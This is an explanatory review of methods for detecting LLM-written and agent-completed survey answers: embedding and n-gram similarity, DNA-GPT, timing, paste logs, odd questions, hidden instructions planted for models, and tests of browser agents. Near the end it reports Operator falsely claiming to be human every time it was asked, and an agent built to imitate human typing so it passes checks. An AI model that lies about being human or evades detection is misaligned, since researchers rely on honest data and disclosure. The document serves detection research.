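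Teachers have had the same problem with programming assignments. *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023) compared submissions with a stock of ChatGPT solutions and flagged those whose closest match was an AI solution with a similarity above a cut-off. In a real class, the teacher doesn't know which AI system students used, and students can vary the prompt or edit the code. AI use was easier to detect on simple tasks because ChatGPT's solutions to them were more uniform. A simple survey question may not give the same advantage, because it also leaves people fewer different things to say.

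Generating more references from the same model adds little. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, from 1.0 to 1.4, but the text became incoherent before its SBERT diversity reached that of the human answers. Zhang, Katoh and Pei generated 20 references per question by running each of four models at five temperatures between 0 and 1, so the references probably represent far fewer than 20 different guesses.

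More varied prompts produce references that match more LLM-written answers, but they can also match more human ones. If the score is the highest similarity to any reference, adding a reference can raise an answer's score but never lower it, whether a person or an LLM wrote the answer. A researcher who tries to cover every plausible prompt therefore also covers more of what people plausibly say.

### Six surveys from before and after ChatGPT

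Zhang, Katoh and Pei tested this filter on six surveys, three from 2021 and three from after ChatGPT's release. They used SBERT and took the highest similarity as the score. These are the shares that the filter flagged when the models had received only the survey question:

| Survey | Date and source | Answers | Average length | Flagged at 0.7 | Flagged at 0.8 | Flagged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
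| Software, app users | June 2021, Reddit and Craigslist | 170 | 30 | 15.88% | 1.18% | 0% |
| Software, non-users | June 2021, Reddit and Craigslist | 313 | 29 | 7.35% | 1.92% | 0.32% |
| Crowdsourcing | September 2021, MTurk | 160 | 33 | 13.12% | 1.25% | 0% |
| **All before ChatGPT** | | 643 | | 11.04% | 1.56% | 0.16% |
| Energy | July 2023, MTurk | 1,166 | 14 | 6.09% | 2.23% | 1.29% |
| Software | March 2024, Prolific | 198 | 23 | 14.65% | 2.53% | 0% |
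| Cybercrime | June 2024, MTurk | 520 | 32 | 15.74% | 13.82% | 4.80% |
| **All after ChatGPT** | | 1,884 | | 9.66% | 5.46% | 2.12% |

(The lengths are presumably in words.)

At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter flagged 71 of 643 answers (11%) from the 2021 surveys, a higher share than after ChatGPT's release. These flags are almost certainly false positives, because the answers predate ChatGPT. A researcher who applied the same cut-off to a new survey and found 10% of answers suspicious therefore couldn't conclude that any of them were LLM-written.

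The drop from 11.04% to 9.66% may be due to short answers in the energy survey, and doesn't mean that people sounded more like models in 2021 than later. The energy survey supplied 62% of the later answers, and they were less than half as long as the earlier ones. Few came close to a reference, perhaps because a 14-word answer has little room to cover the several points in a typical model answer. Without the energy survey, the filter flagged about 15% of the later answers at 0.7. The topics and platforms also differed, so the comparison between the two periods is rough at any cut-off.

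At a threshold of 0.9, the filter flagged one of 643 earlier human answers, a false positive rate of about 0.16%. With only one flagged answer, the 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 0.9%. The filter flagged 40 of the later answers. If the earlier rate carried over, about three of those 40 would be human, or about 16 at the upper end of the interval. The rate may not carry over, because answers to some questions are more predictable than answers to others.

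The earlier surveys contain no LLM-written answers, and nobody knows which of the later ones are LLM-written. The results therefore can't show how many LLM-written answers the filter missed. With *c* for the contamination rate, the share of answers that a filter flags is:

share flagged = TPR × *c* + FPR × (1 − *c*)

At the 0.9 cut-off, the filter flagged 2.12% of the later answers, with a false positive rate of about 0.16%. The share of LLM-written answers it caught depends on how many there were, which is unknown. It caught 98% of them if they made up 2% of the later answers, 20% if they made up 10%, and 7% if they made up 30%. The researchers' estimate of roughly 30% came from asking GPT-3.5 to judge the answers, a separate method with many more false positives.

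Zhang, Katoh and Pei also tried references that the models wrote after being told what sentiment to express. At a cut-off of 0.8, this raised the share of flagged answers from 1.56% to 4.20% in the earlier surveys, but only from 5.46% to 6.26% in the later ones. The extra flags on later answers could easily all be mistakes. The trade-off was better at 0.9, where the share rose from 0.16% to 0.47% in the earlier surveys and from 2.12% to 3.29% in the later ones.

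### Near-copies

The cybercrime survey is the best case for the filter. The counts below follow from the percentages in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, again with references from the bare question:

| Similarity above | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 2021 (643) | 71 | 39 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Cybercrime survey (520) | 82 | 76 | 72 | 59 | 25 |

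Among the human answers from 2021, the number above the threshold falls by 86% when the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8. In the cybercrime survey it falls by only 12%, so very few answers lie in that range and a distinct group lies above it. Respondents who merely agreed with the models would more likely have produced a gradual decline like the one in 2021. The obvious explanation is that several dozen people pasted a model's answer to the question.

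One of these answers, which scored 0.95, argued that society must protect internet users from AI cyberbullying as seriously as from human cyberbullying, that AI can target individuals, and that "measures must be taken". A reference from the study contained all three points and that same phrase. A match on one point would mean little, especially since the question seems to have supplied the comparison between AI and humans, but a match on the whole argument is much harder to attribute to chance.

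Very high similarity is therefore good evidence of LLM use, provided that the answer is long enough that two people would be unlikely to write the same thing. Two people who both write "to save money" will match perfectly. Human answers to the same question from before ChatGPT also help, but the cybercrime survey had none. Without them, a researcher can't be sure how similar an unaided person's answer would be to an LLM's.

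But a cut-off that flags only near-copies misses many LLM-written answers. Of the 72 cybercrime answers that score above 0.8, only 25 score above 0.9. If all 72 were LLM-written, the stricter cut-off would miss about two-thirds of them, plus any LLM-written answers below 0.8. It flagged nobody in the Prolific survey, which is equally consistent with nobody having used an LLM and with respondents having used different prompts.

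### A test with known authors

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, studied reviews of scientific papers and, unlike the survey studies, knew how each text was written. Their human reviews date from 2017 or earlier, and they generated the rest themselves. For each paper they produced 45 reference reviews, running each combination of three models and three prompts five times.

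The highest similarity to a reference was larger, on average, the more a model had contributed to a review. But the distributions overlapped too much for a reliable cut-off. The researchers then trained a classifier on all 45 cosine similarities at once, which gave these results:

| Type of review | Share that the classifier called AI-generated |
|---|---|
| LLM-written, basic prompt | 98.5% |
| LLM-written, prompt with reviewing advice | 98.2% |
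| LLM-written from a person's key points | 90.8% |
| Human, polished by an LLM | 8.2% |
| Human | 4.0% |

The low figure for polished reviews shows an advantage of measuring meaning. Polishing changes the wording but mostly keeps the content, so most LLM-revised texts remain far from the references. This suits a survey researcher who wants to filter out invented opinions but doesn't mind corrected grammar.

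These results are far better than any in the survey studies, but the conditions were also much more favourable. The reviews were about 350 words long, compared with 14 to 33 words for answers in the six surveys. Anyone asking a model for a review has to supply the paper, so the researchers could reproduce most of the prompt. The three models that wrote the references had also written some of the reviews in the dataset. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, which a researcher with a new survey question doesn't have.

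Even so, if a survey filter performed as the classifier did on human reviews and basic prompts, only half of its flags would be correct when LLMs wrote 4% of the answers, and one in five when they wrote 1%.

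## N-gram overlap

N-gram overlap measures only differences in wording, most of which encoders ignore. Two answers score high only if they contain the same words in the same order. The measure needs no encoder, and a researcher can check any score by hand.

### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* neighbouring words. Single words are unigrams and pairs are bigrams, so "reduce air pollution" contains three unigrams and two bigrams ("reduce air" and "air pollution"). If *A* and *B* are the sets of n-grams in two answers, their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

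Jaccard similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

An n-gram that occurs twice in an answer counts once. Researchers choose different values of *n*. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used unigrams and bigrams, while *QUDsim* (2025), a study of similarities in the structure of LLM-generated texts, used n-grams of up to four words. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) used sequences of four characters, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words.

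The researcher gives the earlier question, "Should cities ban cars from their centres?", to a model and keeps the reply as a reference. One respondent gives the question to the same model and submits its reply, which differs from the reference. Another respondent writes an answer unaided.

- **Reference:** "Yes, cities should ban cars from their centres to reduce pollution and make streets safer."
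- **LLM-written answer:** "Yes, removing cars would reduce pollution and create safer streets for people on foot."
- **Human answer:** "yes cities should ban cars from their centres, I nearly got run over last week"

| Compared with the reference | Unigrams in both | Unigrams in either | Jaccard | Bigrams in both | Bigrams in either | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written answer | 7 | 22 | 0.32 | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
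| Human answer | 8 | 22 | 0.36 | 7 | 21 | 0.33 |

The reference has 14 bigrams and the LLM-written answer has 13. They share only "reduce pollution" and "pollution and", so their overlap is 2 / (14 + 13 − 2) = 0.08. The human answer shares seven bigrams with the reference, almost entirely because both repeat the question, so any cut-off that flags the LLM-written answer also flags the human one.

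Deleting the question's words from all three answers helps here. The bigram similarity becomes 0.12 for the LLM-written answer and 0 for the human one. But a third respondent who writes only "Yes, to reduce pollution and noise" would score 0.50, because four of the eight bigrams found in either text appear in both.

### Why a model's text doesn't match itself

The same thing happens with real answers. In the cybercrime survey in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, the near-copy with a cosine similarity of 0.95 has 53 distinct bigrams and its reference has 56 (ignoring punctuation and counting hyphenated words as one). They share 11, so their Jaccard similarity is 11 / 98, or 0.11. Seven of the 11 come from one eight-word run, "measures must be taken to prevent and address".

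Zhang, Katoh and Pei also printed a second reference for that question. Both references begin with the same fourteen words, presumably because both repeat the question, and those words account for 13 of the 14 bigrams they share. Someone who typed only the first thirteen words would have a similarity of 0.36 to the second reference, three times the near-copy's score.

Models vary their wording because they usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, and each choice affects the words after it. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025), a study of making models' output more consistent, measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of tokens (words or pieces of words) in models' answers. With ordinary random sampling, the average was 0.35 for Llama 2 Chat and 0.12 for Mistral. A cut-off that suited Llama 2 Chat would be far too high for Mistral, and bigrams would match less often than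 single tokens.

Different models also tend to make the same points in different words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models' answers across six question categories. Embedding similarity was relatively high in all of them, but BLEU and ROUGE-L, two standard measures of shared wording, were much lower.

Survey answers are also so short that one phrase can determine the score. A 20-word answer has only 19 bigrams. If two such answers have nothing in common except "at the end of the day", they share five of 33 bigrams and score 0.15, more than the near-copy. In the survey of PhD students that Wang, Mamaev and Leckie used, a person's shortest answer was typically two words long, so it had only one bigram to compare.

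Short texts cause similar problems for detectors that score how predictable each word is. According to *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), the scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter. A fixed cut-off can then flag far more human answers as machine-written, or miss more machine-written ones if the average score also shifts.

A difference in length limits the Jaccard score even when every word of the shorter answer matches. In Xu and Malkin's study, the median answer to the drone question had 31 words among suspected LLM users and 12 among the others. Suppose the reference set contains a 31-word model answer, and a respondent pastes one 12-word sentence from it. All 11 bigrams in the pasted sentence match, but the reference answer has 30, so the Jaccard score can't exceed 11/30, or about 0.37.

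One remedy is to divide by the number of n-grams in the collected answer alone. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) calculated such a ratio for words, alongside the Jaccard similarity. The pasted sentence would then score 1, but so would a person's answer of "to reduce pollution" to the question about cars, because both of its bigrams are in the reference.

Light editing also lowers the score, especially for longer sequences. Suppose a respondent pastes a 20-word answer with no repeated words and replaces the third, eighth, thirteenth and eighteenth words with new ones. The edited answer scores 0.67 against the original on unigrams, 0.41 on bigrams and 0.10 on four-word sequences. Longer sequences are less likely to match by chance, but replacing a few words with synonyms breaks most of them.

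### Would combining the two measures help?

Embedding distance is much less sensitive to rewording than n-gram overlap is. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, a model rephrased human-written documents. The Jaccard similarity between the original and rephrased versions was below 0.6 on every dataset, while the average cosine similarity was above 0.93.

Wording can carry information that an encoder mostly discards. Xu and Malkin asked participants for the shape of a red ball. About 80% of suspected LLM users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while 69% of the other participants wrote "round" or "circle". An encoder would probably treat these answers as nearly equivalent. But up to 31% of the other participants may also have written "sphere" or "spherical". If 31% did, and 4% of answers were LLM-written, only about one in ten answers flagged for those words would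 come from an LLM.

Using both measures seems sensible, since one overreacts to wording and the other barely reacts to it. But LLM-written and human answers can produce the same combinations of scores:

| Embedding similarity | N-gram overlap | LLM-written answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Nearly the same output as a reference | Repeats the question and a common reason |
| High | Low | The reference's points in new words | The reference's points in the person's own words |
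| Low | Low | Output from a prompt the researcher didn't foresee | An unusual story or opinion |

The second row is the hardest because it covers both ordinary LLM-written answers and ordinary human ones. In the third row, both measures fail because they depend on the same reference set, which doesn't contain the respondent's prompt.

A researcher could flag only answers that exceed the cut-offs for both embedding distance and n-gram overlap. Suppose embedding distance catches 60% of LLM-written answers, n-gram overlap catches 30%, and each wrongly flags 5% of human answers. The combined filter can catch at most 30% of LLM-written answers. If the two measures wrongly flagged human answers independently, the combined false positive rate would be 0.25%, and precision could reach 83% when LLMs wrote 4% of all answers. If each measure also flags half of the human answers that the other wrongly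 flags, the false positive rate is 2.5% and precision is at most 33%.

The mistakes probably coincide to some extent, since repeating the question raises both scores. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared answers to creativity tests from people and models. Even with common words such as "the" removed, the models' answers had far more words in common than the human ones. The paper concluded that this partly explained why the models' answers were so close in the embedding space, because an encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share words. High embedding and overlap scores are therefore not fully independent evidence.

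Flagging answers that exceed either cut-off would catch more LLM-written ones, but it would also produce both measures' false positives.

### DNA-GPT and the missing prompt

An older method avoids some of the guesswork about prompts by giving a model part of the suspect text. In *DNA-GPT*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) cut a text in the middle, had a model write a new ending from the first part, and compared the n-grams in the new ending with those in the original ending. The idea is that a model is more likely to reproduce its own continuation than a person's. The method needed no training, and in tests on four English datasets and one German dataset it outperformed a classifier that OpenAI had trained on millions of texts.

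Later researchers found it much less dependable. *DetectZoo* (2026), which reran many detectors with one toolkit, gives these AUROCs for DNA-GPT:

| Dataset | Text from ChatGPT | Text from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (encyclopedia passages) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.83 | 0.73 |

In three settings in *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), n-gram overlap had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.47 and 0.45. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 13% of machine-generated texts in the first setting and less than 3% in the other two, where flagging texts at random would have caught 5%.

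Random word choice is again part of the problem. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), DNA-GPT did quite poorly unless the settings confined the model to its most likely words, though the researchers acknowledged that their setup was far from the one its developers had intended. Survey conditions are even worse, because someone running a survey knows the question but not what else the respondent told the model. *ExaGPT* (2025), which used DNA-GPT for comparison, gave it the original prompt and the same temperature, and had it write ten endings per text for commercial models.

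Survey answers also leave DNA-GPT very little text to compare. Half of a 20-word answer is ten words, or nine bigrams, and half of a 12-word answer has only five bigrams. Even detectors that use the whole text do worse as it gets shorter, including on texts much longer than these answers. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays of about 300 words in steps to 50, and every detector it tested got worse.

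Slowness is a common complaint about DNA-GPT, but it would matter less here. *SPADE* (2026) reports that DNA-GPT takes about 7.5 seconds per 100 words, so 1,000 answers of 30 words each would take under 40 minutes.

### Copied text and leftover phrases

N-gram overlap is much better at finding copied text, and a researcher doesn't need a reference set to compare respondents with each other. It is more useful to look for long identical sequences than to average overlap across a whole answer, which can hide them. A simple program can list every eight-word sequence in every answer, remove those that come from the question, and show which ones appear in more than one respondent's answers. A set of 1,000 answers of 30 words each has only 23,000 such sequences. Two people will often both write "to reduce pollution", but are unlikely to write the same eight words in a row by chance unless those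 words form a familiar saying.

Two answers that share a long match probably have a common source, but it need not be an LLM. Both respondents may have copied the same web page, or one person may be running several accounts, as may have happened on MTurk in Xu and Malkin's study. These answers would not be independent, but a researcher who counted them all as LLM-written would overestimate the contamination rate.

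The search misses LLM-written answers that have no match in the dataset. Chatbots sample their words at random, so most users get slightly different text, and even an answer pasted unedited will seldom match a reference word for word. A shared run of words, like the eight in the cybercrime example, is more likely.

The share of distinct n-grams in a pool of answers falls as the pool grows, so a larger group looks more repetitive even if its members write no more alike. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* had 50 model answers per prompt but only about three human ones, so it averaged the Jaccard similarity over pairs of answers.

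Phrases that chatbots use about themselves are stronger evidence of an LLM. In experiments by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, GPT-4 sometimes refused to describe life as a member of a group, with replies such as "As an artificial intelligence, I don't have personal experiences". Searching survey answers for "as an artificial intelligence" would find such replies, and searching for "glad to assist" would find the chatbot message that embedding distance missed in Zhang, Katoh and Pei's study. Someone should read each match, especially in a survey about AI, where people may quote these phrases.

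Such searches will miss most LLM-written answers. In experiments by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, refusals made up less than 5% of each model's replies. Respondents can also delete any phrase that gives them away. One of Xu and Malkin's participants pasted text containing "Ask ChatGPT", a label that appears when a user selects part of a ChatGPT reply, but removed those words before submitting the answer. Only the record of the pasted text still contained them.

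## Response time and other records of behaviour

To use embedding distance or n-gram overlap, a researcher has to guess what a model would have written. Records of behaviour don't require this guess because they show how the text got into the answer box. Response time is the easiest to collect, since survey software usually stores it already.

### What survey software times

Survey tools log when a respondent opened and submitted the survey, and many can time individual pages. Qualtrics, for example, has a hidden page timer that records the number of clicks and the seconds until the first click, the last click and the submission.

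Total survey time is a poor guide to how any one answer was written. In Xu and Malkin's study, participants who showed no sign of LLM use took a median of just over six minutes. A minute saved on one question would be indistinguishable from differences in how fast people read and how often they stop. Page time is more informative if the page has only one open-ended question, but it still includes reading, thinking, writing and interruptions. Click times don't separate these well, because someone who waits 40 seconds before the first click may be asking a chatbot or thinking.

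Researchers who treat response time as a sign of automation usually look for people who finish quickly. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for the lab's own researchers, lists unusually fast completion among its warning signs. The comment *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* warns that agents can produce long answers in seconds. Models can write that quickly, but the recorded time also includes the time a respondent takes to get the answer from the model.

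### Typing 60 words or pasting them

Suppose a question calls for an answer of about 60 words. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, put the average typing speed at 52 words or 260 characters a minute. At that speed, the answer takes 69 seconds to type. A slow typist at 30 words a minute needs two minutes, and a fast one at 80 needs 45 seconds. The other times in this table are rough guesses:

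| Writing unaided | Seconds | Using a chatbot | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the question | 5–15 | Read the question, or skip it | 0–15 |
| Think | 5–40 | Copy it and open the chatbot | 5–15 |
| Type 60 words | 45–120 | Paste it, perhaps with an instruction | 3–30 |
| Reread and correct | 0–25 | Wait for the reply | 3–20 |
| | | Read the reply, or skip it | 0–20 |
| | | Copy it into the survey | 5–15 |
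| | | Shorten or edit it | 0–35 |
| **Total** | **55–200** | **Total** | **16–150** |

Any time between 55 and 150 seconds fits both respondents. If either of them stops for up to two minutes to answer a message or make tea, the ranges grow to 55–320 seconds for the person writing unaided and 16–270 seconds for the chatbot user, and they overlap from 55 to 270. Only a time below 55 seconds would then point to a chatbot, and anyone who used one but paused for a minute would take longer than that.

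A chatbot may not save any time on shorter answers. The median answer to the drone question among Xu and Malkin's other participants had 12 words, which an average typist can enter in 14 seconds. Getting an answer of that length from a chatbot could easily take longer. People may still use one to avoid thinking, but a filter that flags fast respondents won't catch them.

### Four suspicious participants among 1,648

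Dividing an answer's length by the time it took is fairer than using time alone, because long answers should take longer. Pilli and Nallur did this in a study of how people make decisions during a conversation. Their 1,648 Prolific participants typed answers to a chatbot, which asked about their preferences and then gave them a choice, such as whether to stay in a job or move.

Pilli and Nallur inspected the answers of participants who had entered more than 4.3 characters per second, roughly the average typing speed. The clock also ran while people read the question, so they had to type faster than that to exceed the cut-off. Many of the flagged cases were short answers that people had typed quickly. Only four participants had clearly submitted AI-generated text, with signs such as unnaturally structured reasoning over several paragraphs. Pilli and Nallur identified these four by reading,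 without ground truth, and didn't report how many participants the cut-off flagged, so the filter's precision is unknown.

A 60-word answer has about 300 characters, so a cut-off of 4.3 characters per second amounts to 70 seconds. It would flag a fast typist who finishes in 55 seconds and miss a chatbot user who takes 80. The method works better for long answers, but respondents rarely write 300 words in a survey box. At that length the cut-off is almost six minutes, and few people could type an answer in less time, though most could paste one.

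In one of Pilli and Nallur's two experiments, participants took an average of 13.2 seconds per answer in a simple dialogue and 24.5 seconds in a complex one. They argued that people using an LLM would have answered faster in the complex dialogue, with times closer to those in the simple one. This is reasonable evidence that most participants did their own work, but it can't rule out a minority who didn't. If 5% of the people in the complex dialogue had answered at the speed of the simple one, the average would have fallen by only about half a second.

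Agents are not always fast either. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's browser agent Operator complete a survey 100 times. It took 6.6 minutes on average, while the researchers took about 2.5. They had written the questions, so an ordinary respondent would presumably have been slower. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that was hardest to detect took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people.

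Van der Stigchel and colleagues raised concerns in a letter about bots in online experiments that measure reactions. The reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, objected that unusual reaction times do not imply bots.

### Two rules about copying and pasting

A log of what people do on the page is more informative than a clock. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse activity, each departure from the survey's browser tab, and the text that participants copied or pasted. They went through all of this by hand and arrived at two rules. A participant was a suspected LLM user if either one applied:

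- The participant copied text from the survey at least once and pasted text from outside it at least once, with at least ten words involved.
- The participant pasted at least once for every open-ended question. There were three such questions in the five-minute survey, and the researchers kept the threshold at three for the longer version.

Xu and Malkin designed the first rule to avoid flagging people who copy an unfamiliar term to look it up, or who move a phrase from the survey into their answer. The second rule covers people who give a model the question another way but still paste its replies. Both rules are much stricter than flagging any copying or pasting. About 61 of the 199 participants copied or pasted something, and 17 of them met neither rule.

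The rules miss people who retype a model's answer, who use a model for only some questions without copying the question text, or whose software enters text without pasting it. Xu and Malkin doubt that many people retype answers, because retyping saves little time.

These rules also catch some people who wrote their own answers. Someone who drafts every answer in a word processor, or runs each one through a grammar checker and pastes it back, meets the second rule. A person with limited English could meet the first by pasting the question into a translation program, writing an answer in another language and pasting in the translation. The log would look much like a chatbot user's, although the opinion is the respondent's own. Xu and Malkin suggest telling participants not to write in an external editor, which should help with those who draft in a word processor.

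Nobody knows the error rates of the two rules. Xu and Malkin derived the rules from the same participants they applied them to. They had tried to get ground truth in a pilot study by randomly assigning 88 students to use an LLM or not. But the students behaved differently from people online. For instance, they didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some left several paragraphs of obvious model text in their answers.

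Xu and Malkin also asked participants whether they had used an LLM, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. Someone who clicks at random may falsely admit to using one. Xu and Malkin argue that this hardly matters, because a researcher would want to discard that person's answers anyway. That is sensible for cleaning data, but false admissions still inflate an estimate of LLM use.

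Other teams compare the number of keystrokes with the length of the answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* also reports a manual review of each flagged participant's recorded keystrokes to see whether the person could have typed the answer. This check can show that text came from somewhere else, but not that it came from a model.

The best evidence on false positives comes from Zhang and colleagues, who flagged pasting, too few keystrokes, and typing that was unusually fast or regular. They allowed for patterns that autocomplete produces. None of their 211 in-person participants were flagged, so the false positive rate was probably below about 1.4%. But research assistants ran those sessions, and people at home may be more likely to look things up or paste their own notes.

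Pasted text can also contain unusual characters. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered an experiment with about 450 people to test whether quotation marks can identify chatbot text. The proposed rule flags answers that mix straight and curly quotation marks or contain only straight ones. The registry entry gives no results. Many computer keyboards produce straight marks in a web form, so the rule could flag many people who typed their own answers.

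### Tab switches and mouse clicks

Suspected LLM users left the survey's browser tab significantly more often than the other participants. Xu and Malkin tried flagging everyone who left at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This rule matched their labels for 79.9% of the 199 participants. Flagging nobody would have matched the labels for 76.9%, because only 46 participants were suspected users.

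The F1 score is more revealing because it ignores the people whom a filter correctly leaves alone. It combines precision with the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Xu and Malkin report an F1 of .545, which implies, given the accuracy and group sizes, that the rule caught 24 of the 46 suspected users and wrongly flagged 18 of the 153 others. Its precision was therefore 57%. If 4% of the respondents in a dataset used an LLM, the same error rates would give a precision of only 16%.

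Even these figures may overstate how well tab switching identifies LLM use. Most of the suspected users were classified that way because they pasted text from elsewhere, which usually requires leaving the tab, so the test was partly circular. Participants may also leave the tab for innocent reasons, such as checking an email or looking up a word.

Mouse clicks were no use at all. Suspected users clicked 71.8 times on average and the others 69.1 times (p = .996).

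### When pasting was disabled

A researcher might block pasting to keep respondents from pasting in model text. When Xu and Malkin did this on MTurk, they estimated much less LLM use than in the version that allowed pasting, though the two estimates aren't directly comparable without the pasting rules.

Blocking pasting didn't improve the data much. In the group that couldn't paste, 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, or "traffic jam" to one about how companies should combine data. In the same group, 13.7% had no keystroke records, although everyone in the other groups had them. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants had interfered with the script that blocked pasting and recorded the keys. Some answers still looked like a chatbot's, including a 72-word reply to a question about a dinner guest.

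The researchers therefore recommend allowing participants to paste text. Blocking it may discourage some people from using an LLM, but it removes the most useful evidence about those who use one anyway. They expect the measure to work better on platforms with more conscientious participants, but they didn't test this.

### Questions that models answer differently

Attention checks are questions with obvious answers that catch people who aren't reading. Models can easily answer the multiple-choice kind. Xu and Malkin instead asked two short open-ended questions, "What's the shape of a red ball?" and "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?"

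On the ball question, the choice between "sphere" and "round" was a weak clue, but answer length was somewhat better. Among suspected LLM users, 41.3% wrote more than one word, such as a full sentence saying that a red ball typically has a spherical shape, compared with 5.9% of the others.

On the dinner question, 16 of the 46 suspected users chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did. Those participants were more likely to name someone close to them, such as a dead relative, or a performer such as Taylor Swift.

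The survey also had a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood an explanation. Xu and Malkin tried three commercial models on it, and all three answered correctly, yet suspected LLM users did worse on it than other respondents. The suspected users may have used a model for the text boxes and clicked carelessly through the rest.

The next table treats each of these signs as a filter. The last column assumes that 4% of respondents use an LLM and that the error rates carry over:

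| Sign | Suspected users, of 46 | Others, of 153 | Precision at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the tab at least once per open-ended question | 24 | 18 | 16% |
| Failed the comprehension question | 15 | 14 | 13% |
| Wrote more than one word about the ball | 19 | 9 | 23% |
| Chose a scientist for dinner | 16 | 1 | 69% |

The dinner question looks far better than the rest, but its false positive rate is based on one person. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 3.6%, at which precision would fall to 29%. Xu and Malkin also noticed the tendency to name scientists only after sorting the answers into 11 categories, and a pattern found that way often weakens in new data. Most suspected users came from MTurk, where one person may have held several accounts, so six answers of "Alan Turing" may not be independent. The names that models give most often will also change as companies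 release new models. Researchers would do better to test such a question on current models before each survey than to rely on a list of names from 2025.

Martherus and colleagues took another approach, asking three questions that most people can't answer but a model can, such as how to write a short program in Fortran, an old programming language. Operator answered two of the questions correctly every time and the Fortran question correctly in all but three runs. But a few people know Fortran, and others might look up the answer.

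Researchers can also put hidden text in a survey that tells a model to give a particular odd response. People don't see the text, so anyone who gives that response has probably used a model. Results so far conflict. Hidden instructions failed to expose Operator in 2025, but two versions were among the five most effective tests in Zhang and colleagues' study. Each of those five flagged more than 40% of commercial agents given simple instructions and fewer than 2% of the in-person participants. A screen reader may read hidden text aloud to a blind respondent, so researchers should check for that before excluding anyone.

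### Letting browser agents take the survey

Xu and Malkin found no sign that agents had taken part in their 2025 survey, so in February 2026 they ran some themselves. They tested the browser agents of Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on three versions of the survey. Each agent received one of three kinds of instruction: to fill out the survey, to do so as someone strongly for or against new technology, or to do so without being detected. With ten runs of each combination, there were 270 runs in all. The table shows how many of the 30 runs each agent completed on each version:

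| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| With a request not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| With pasting disabled | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Only 63 of the 270 runs ended in a completed survey. Gemini declined every time, because the consent form showed that the survey needed real people. Instructions to avoid detection reduced completions to 9 out of 90, compared with 24 for the plain instruction and 30 for the one that included an opinion.

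Asking respondents not to use AI was much more effective against agents than any other measure tested. It stopped Claude completely. Perplexity's agent completed seven runs, and each time it chose the option for respondents who could not guarantee that they would avoid AI, so a researcher could easily have removed those surveys.

Asking about AI use also worked well. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent's answers disclosed that an LLM had helped, though two of those named the wrong LLM. The logs also contained clues. Perplexity's agent triggered paste events, while Claude's entered text without any of the keyboard events that typing normally produces.

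Operator behaved quite differently a year earlier, when Martherus and colleagues ran it in March and April 2025. It claimed to be human every time they asked, although no prompt told it to lie, and it passed every attention check, including one about riding a dinosaur to work. Its answers to repeated questions about age matched in all 71 runs with a demographic profile, but in only 28% of the 29 runs without one. It still left plenty of traces. It pasted text even when told to type, connected from data centres rather than homes, and gave one of three famous ZIP codes in over 80% of runs.

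Both studies tested particular products on particular dates, so they are a weak basis for predicting what agents do in December 2026. Martherus and colleagues also had no human respondents for comparison, so they could not estimate false positives. Xu and Malkin add that real users might write more detailed instructions than the ones in their study.

### Are agents present in real samples?

In 2025, Sean Westwood published a study of an agent he had built that gave coherent answers, passed his checks, and imitated human typing and mouse movements. He considered such agents a potentially existential threat to online survey research. He and Samuel Frederick then audited one platform using records of typing speed and pasting, and reported that contamination was real and substantial.

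Rothschild and colleagues, a group that includes Prolific researchers, think this evidence is insufficient. In a reply that the journal *PNAS* rejected in May 2026, they complain that Westwood withheld his agent's code, and that he and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. They also think the audit's rate is inflated, because they saw no sign that the pair had first applied known measures against LLM use.

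Westwood has a similar complaint about Prolific's detector, which outsiders can't examine. He turned down an invitation to collaborate on the company's study of ten platforms, and has pointed to its financial stake in the result. According to Retraction Watch, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents in a test, and none of the 124 completed by people. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed 25 surveys. The test didn't include Westwood's own agent, so it doesn't show whether the detector would have caught it.

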